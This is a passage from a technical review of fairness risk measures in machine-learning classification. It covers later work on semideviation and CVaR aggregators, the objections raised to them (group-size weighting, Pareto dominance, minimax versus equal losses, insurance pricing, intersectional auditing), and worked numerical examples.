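Dentcheva and Tian (2025), in *Robust and Fair Multi-Class Classification via Systemic Risk*, apply coherent risk measures at more than one level. They first split the data by true class, then split each class by sensitive feature. Inside a class, they combine the groups' risks with the mean-upper-semideviation, which adds a penalty only for risks above the average. For two groups with shares p₁ and p₂ and risks r₁ and r₂, it is

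p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + κ·p₁p₂·|r₁ − r₂|, with κ between 0 and 1

When applied to subgroup risks with κ above zero, this aggregator satisfies all seven of the 2019 axioms. It cannot be made as strict as CVaR. With two equal groups, its strongest setting, κ = 1, is the same as CVaR at α = 1/3. The larger change from the 2019 method is the split by true class, which compares, for example, women who would repay a loan with men who would. This brings the method closer to equalised odds than to equal error rates.

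They tested fairness on a UCI survey of drug use among 1,885 people, predicting whether a person had used a drug in the last year. Gender was the sensitive feature, and they flipped it for 20% of the records used for training and validation. Over 20 runs, they compared their classifier, CNACR, with a plain SVM and with HDRFC, a robust classifier with fairness constraints. The EO-ratio is the lower of the two groups' true positive rates divided by the higher, so 1 is ideal. F1 measures accuracy by combining precision and recall.

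| Method | F1 | EO-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CNACR | 0.810 | 0.896 |
| HDRFC | 0.793 | 0.869 |
| SVM | 0.815 | 0.788 |

The gain over the SVM is large. The gain in EO-ratio over HDRFC is less than half the standard deviation across runs (about 0.06), and Dentcheva and Tian acknowledge the overlap.

Dentcheva and Tian cite *Fairness Risk Measures* only in their next paper, *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures* (2026), where they credit it with the result that every fairness risk measure is coherent. They now use a semideviation penalty between classes as well as between groups. Both of their test problems have only two classes, despite the paper's title, but at least one has more than two groups.

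Over 100 runs on the Adult dataset, CNACR raised the EO-ratio for gender from the SVM's 0.833 to 0.953. A classifier with Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint reached 0.948, which was not significantly different from CNACR's result. With three racial groups, CNACR raised the ratio from 0.743 to 0.876 and beat the covariance method by a small but significant 0.0175.

The second data set concerns public health insurance. Dentcheva and Tian trained on Californians and tested on eight states, including California. With ten groups formed from sex and race, CNACR's EO-ratio averaged 0.665, compared with 0.565 for the SVM, and was higher in every state. Average F1 was almost the same, at 0.669 for CNACR and 0.670 for the SVM. CNACR had a higher F1 than the SVM in five states, but the lowest of all the methods in Florida, Georgia and Texas. In Texas, CNACR scored 0.640 and the SVM scored 0.675.

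Dentcheva and Tian also varied the strength of each penalty separately. On Adult, raising the penalty between groups from 0 to 1 increased the EO-ratio for gender from 0.851 to 0.950. On the insurance data, raising it had almost no effect, and the improvement came from the penalty between classes. That penalty does not compare groups, and it probably helps by raising true positive rates for every group, which brings their ratios closer to 1. The Adult results are therefore the better evidence that penalising differences between subgroup risks makes a classifier fairer, but they are for semideviation, not CVaR.

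## What have later researchers objected to, and do the objections hold?

Few later critics addressed *Fairness Risk Measures* directly. Most wrote about risk measures, CVaR or group fairness in general, and their arguments apply to the 2019 proposal only where it depends on those ideas.

### A low score can hide a large gap

Fadina and Schmidt (2024), in *When fairness metrics fail*, object to all fairness methods based on risk measures. Such a measure reduces all the groups to one number, which depends heavily on how large each group is. They argue that keeping this number low does not keep the difference between the groups small. They make the point briefly and give no example, but it is easy to test.

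Suppose a predictor is wrong about 10% of a majority that makes up 95% of the population, and about 90% of the remaining 5%. At α = 0.5, the worst half of the population contains the whole minority and a large part of the majority:

CVaR = (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.18

The mean error rate is 0.14, so the deviation, R − E, is only 0.04, although the groups' error rates differ by 0.8. A predictor with an error rate of 0.19 in both groups would have a CVaR of 0.19, compared with 0.18 here, so minimising CVaR would select the predictor that is wrong about nine in ten members of the minority.

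The result changes if the designer changes the weights or α:

| Group weights | α | CVaR for risks 0.1 and 0.9 | Deviation | CVaR for risks 0.19 and 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 5% | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.19 |

Williamson and Menon allow weights other than the true group shares, and their training objective weights the groups equally, so the objection does not apply to the method they ran. It does hold for CVaR with population weights and a moderate α. If the worse-served of two groups has a share p of at most 1 − α, the deviation is αp/(1 − α) times the gap. In the first row of the table, the gap is 20 times the deviation.

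Equal weights help less when there are many groups. If one of 100 equally weighted groups has a risk of 0.9 and the rest have a risk of 0.1, CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0.116. A designer who needs a firm limit on the gap could use Definition 3 with the deviation measure D set to the largest subgroup risk minus the smallest, which doesn't depend on group sizes.

Fadina and Schmidt's main argument is about consequences. In their college example, completing a degree is worth 170,000 to a student and every other outcome is worth nothing. The college admits 80% of applicants from each of two groups, which satisfies demographic parity. But 90% of the admitted students in one group finish, compared with 70% in the other, so the average benefit per applicant differs by 27,200. Even if the college admitted every applicant from the group with the lower completion rate, a difference of 3,400 would remain.

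This example is a stronger objection to demographic parity than to the 2019 definition, which lets the designer choose the loss. If the loss is the shortfall from 170,000, the subgroup risks are 47,600 and 74,800, and they differ by the same 27,200.

### CVaR ignores the groups outside the worst share

With four groups of equal size and α = 0.5, subgroup risks of (0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40) both give a CVaR of 0.35, because CVaR averages only the two highest risks. The second pattern is worse for groups 1 and 2 and better for no group. Monotonicity rules out a lower CVaR for the second pattern but allows the two to be equal.

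Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups*, object that training with CVaR over individual examples ignores every example whose loss is below the threshold. The objection applies equally to CVaR over groups, including the 2019 paper's experiments with α of 0.5 or more.

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, had already proposed a criterion that excludes such outcomes. One predictor dominates another if it gives no group a higher risk and at least one group a lower risk. The Pareto front is the set of predictors that no other candidate dominates, and Martinez and colleagues say that a predictor on it does "no unnecessary harm". They choose the predictor on the front with the smallest worst-group risk. If both of the patterns above are achievable, the second is not on the front.

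They also show that any predictor that minimises a weighted sum of the group risks, with every weight positive, lies on the front. CVaR has no such guarantee because its worst-case reweighting can give some groups a weight of zero. Papadaki and colleagues repair this by mixing in the mean. With a mixing weight η between 0 and 1, their objective, applied here to subgroup risks, becomes

(1 − η)·CVaR_α(L(f)) + η·E(L(f))

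At η = 0.1, the two patterns score 0.340 and 0.345, which breaks the tie in the right direction. A dominated predictor now always scores worse than the one that dominates it, because its CVaR is no lower and its mean is higher.

The 2019 framework already contains this remedy. CVaR equals the mean plus its deviation, D, so the mixed objective is

E(L(f)) + (1 − η)·D(L(f))

This is Williamson and Menon's penalised objective with λ = 1 − η. Plain CVaR corresponds to λ = 1, and any λ strictly between 0 and 1 breaks the ties while still satisfying all seven axioms (for α above 0). The objection therefore holds for the paper's main example, but a designer can fix the defect without leaving the framework.

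Papadaki and colleagues note that when a group can be any set of individuals, there is a small, critical group size at which the method produces a classifier that gives every class the same probability, even with a little of the mean mixed in (a small η). This is a concern for how "Fairness Risk Measures" treats continuous features, since each person can then be a separate group.

### Equal losses, or the best result for the worst-off?

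Definition 1 calls a predictor perfectly fair when all groups have the same average loss. In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) argue that this is often the wrong aim and that designers should instead minimize the largest group error. They give the example of predicting which children are at risk of harm at home. Most of the families involved are disadvantaged, so equalizing errors by raising one group's without lowering another's cannot count as redistribution from rich to poor.

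A minimax solution, which makes the largest group error as small as possible, is at least as good for every group as any equal-error solution from the same set of models. If a model gives every group the same error, that error is also its largest group error, so it cannot be lower than any group's error in the minimax solution. Martinez and colleagues prove a similar result, and add that a policymaker who insists on equality can start from their solution and raise the risks of the better-served groups.

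Diana and colleagues' algorithm trains a model repeatedly. After each round, it increases every group's weight, with larger increases for groups with higher error. The final predictor picks one of the trained models at random. They compared this algorithm with Agarwal and colleagues' method for equalising errors on COMPAS, a set of 4,904 arrest records from Broward County, Florida. Both methods predicted whether a person would reoffend within two years, with groups defined by race and by sex.

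| Method | Lowest group error | Highest group error |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 0.295 | 0.325 |
| Equal errors | about 0.38 | about 0.39 |

Equalising the errors made the predictions worse for every group, including those that had started with the highest error. However, these are errors on the training data, and the classifier was a heuristic that may not minimise the error rate. If one could raise each better-served group's error separately, every group could have an error of 0.325, so equality alone does not require errors as high as 0.38. Diana and colleagues explain that the available models could equalise the errors only by doing worse on everyone.

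Their other comparison better isolates the harm done by requiring equal errors. They used linear regression, which has an exact solution, to predict hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul from 8,760 records, with the four seasons as groups. Moving from the minimax model to the equal-error model raised the errors for winter and autumn and left those for the other two seasons unchanged. Fairness between seasons doesn't matter, but the same thing can happen with groups of people.

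CVaR mostly fits Diana and colleagues' position, although Definition 1 fits the opposing one. On COMPAS, every group's error under the minimax model is below every group's error under the equal-error model, so the minimax model has the lower CVaR at any α. For two groups of equal size, CVaR at α = 0.25 is 0.30 when both risks are 0.3 and 0.233 when they are 0.1 and 0.3, so minimising it favours the unequal pair. From α = 0.5 upwards, CVaR is the same for both pairs. Only someone who uses Definition 3 as a constraint aims for equality for its own sake.

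CVaR also differs from the minimax objective because, unless α is near the top of its range, it depends on more than the worst group's risk. For example, suppose one model gives three equal groups risks of (0.10, 0.30, 0.40) and another gives them (0.20, 0.15, 0.45). At α = 1/3, CVaR averages the two highest risks, which gives 0.35 for the first model and 0.325 for the second. Minimizing CVaR therefore selects the second model, which has a higher maximum risk but a lower second-highest risk. When α is near 1, it selects the first.

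Diana and colleagues offer another compromise: minimise the overall error while keeping every group's error below a chosen cap. A policymaker may find the cap, which is an error rate, easier to interpret than α, which is a share of the population.

Requiring equal losses raises the overall loss especially when one group is inherently harder to predict. Let a_b be the lowest average loss that any rule can achieve on group b, and let r be everyone else's average loss divided by group b's. Than (2026) proves in *No-Free-Fairness* that when r is at most 1, the overall loss is at least r·a_b. Suppose group b is a tenth of the population with an unavoidable error of 0.20, and a rule could get everyone else's error down to 0.02. The best overall error is then 0.038, but exact equality (r = 1) raises it to at least 0.20. The bound limits fairness only in the sense of equal losses, although Than presents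 it as a limit on fairness in general. The minimax objective, for example, allows group errors of 0.20 and 0.02.

A difference between groups can also matter when every prediction is as good as possible. Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *α-Fair Insurance Pricing*, point out that fairness in insurance concerns who bears the cost, whereas most machine-learning definitions concern predictions. They cite the 2019 paper once, without criticising it, but insurance pricing shows a limit to using prediction error as the loss. If an insurer charges each person the expected claim given all their attributes, including sex, the squared error is as low as it can be for both sexes. Every aggregator that satisfies monotonicity then rates these prices at least as good as any others, however much more one sex pays.

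Zhang and colleagues instead require a minimum ratio between the lowest and highest premiums for people who differ only in the sensitive feature. On one simulated data set, raising that ratio from 0.01 to 0.99 increased the squared error on test data from 1,659 to 12,798. Williamson and Menon's framework would allow the premium itself to be used as the loss, but that loss would be lowest if the insurer charged nothing. The insurer would also have to require that premiums cover claims, as Zhang and colleagues do.

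### Many intersecting groups are hard to measure

Each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, so ten attributes give 1,024 groups and twenty give over a million. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, study how much data an auditor needs to check a finished model across that many groups. They compare each group's rate of, for instance, favourable predictions with the average rate. The auditor must decide whether the largest gap is zero or at least some threshold t.

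They prove that, for equally common groups, any such test on randomly drawn people needs a sample size proportional to the number of groups divided by t². With 50,000 people, t = 0.1 and more than about 200,000 groups, every such test has an error probability of at least 45%, barely better than guessing. Eighteen yes-or-no attributes are enough to define that many groups.

Replacing the largest gap with the CVaR of the gaps makes the task much easier. For fixed α and t, the required sample grows at most with the square root of the number of groups, and they show that no test can improve on this rate when the groups are equally common. The saving arises because the auditor does not estimate each group's rate. The test estimates the variance of the rates across groups, using the inequality

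variance of group rates ≥ (1 − α)·(CVaR of the gaps)²

Two people from the same group are enough to contribute to that estimate. With a million equally common groups, a random sample begins to contain such pairs after roughly a thousand people, long before it includes someone from every group. An auditor who can choose which groups to sample, and take two or more people from each, needs even fewer people, and the number needed does not depend on how many groups there are, provided that no group is too large.

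In exchange, the guarantee is weaker. Suppose there are 1,024 equal groups and a model treats just one of them differently, with a gap of about 0.5. At α = 0.9, the CVaR of the gaps is only about 0.005. Monteiro Paes and colleagues' simulations favour CVaR because a fifth of the groups received worse treatment. They acknowledge that their approach could overlook gaps for rare groups. Their test also distinguishes only between a CVaR of exactly zero and a CVaR above the threshold, while a real model will often have small gaps that put it between the two.

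Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that they adopt their definition from the 2019 paper, and mistakenly say that the paper also applies CVaR to the gaps. Williamson and Menon apply it to the subgroup risks. The difference matters because a gap is an absolute difference, so a group that the model serves unusually well raises the score as much as one that it serves unusually badly. If the gaps are in error rates, predictor A, with risks of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, scores 0.15 at α = 0.5, while a coin toss scores zero. The CVaR of the gaps may be useful for an audit, but as a training objective it would reward levelling down.

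The square-root result therefore does not carry over to the 2019 method. Williamson and Menon's training objective requires an average loss for every group, and with 50,000 examples and 262,144 groups, most groups would have no examples. A developer could merge groups, but this might hide a badly served group inside a larger one. Treating each example as its own group avoids empty groups but removes the sensitive features from the objective. Weighting groups equally answers Fadina and Schmidt's objection when there are two groups, but it makes the problem worse here because a group with three examples has as much influence as one with three thousand.
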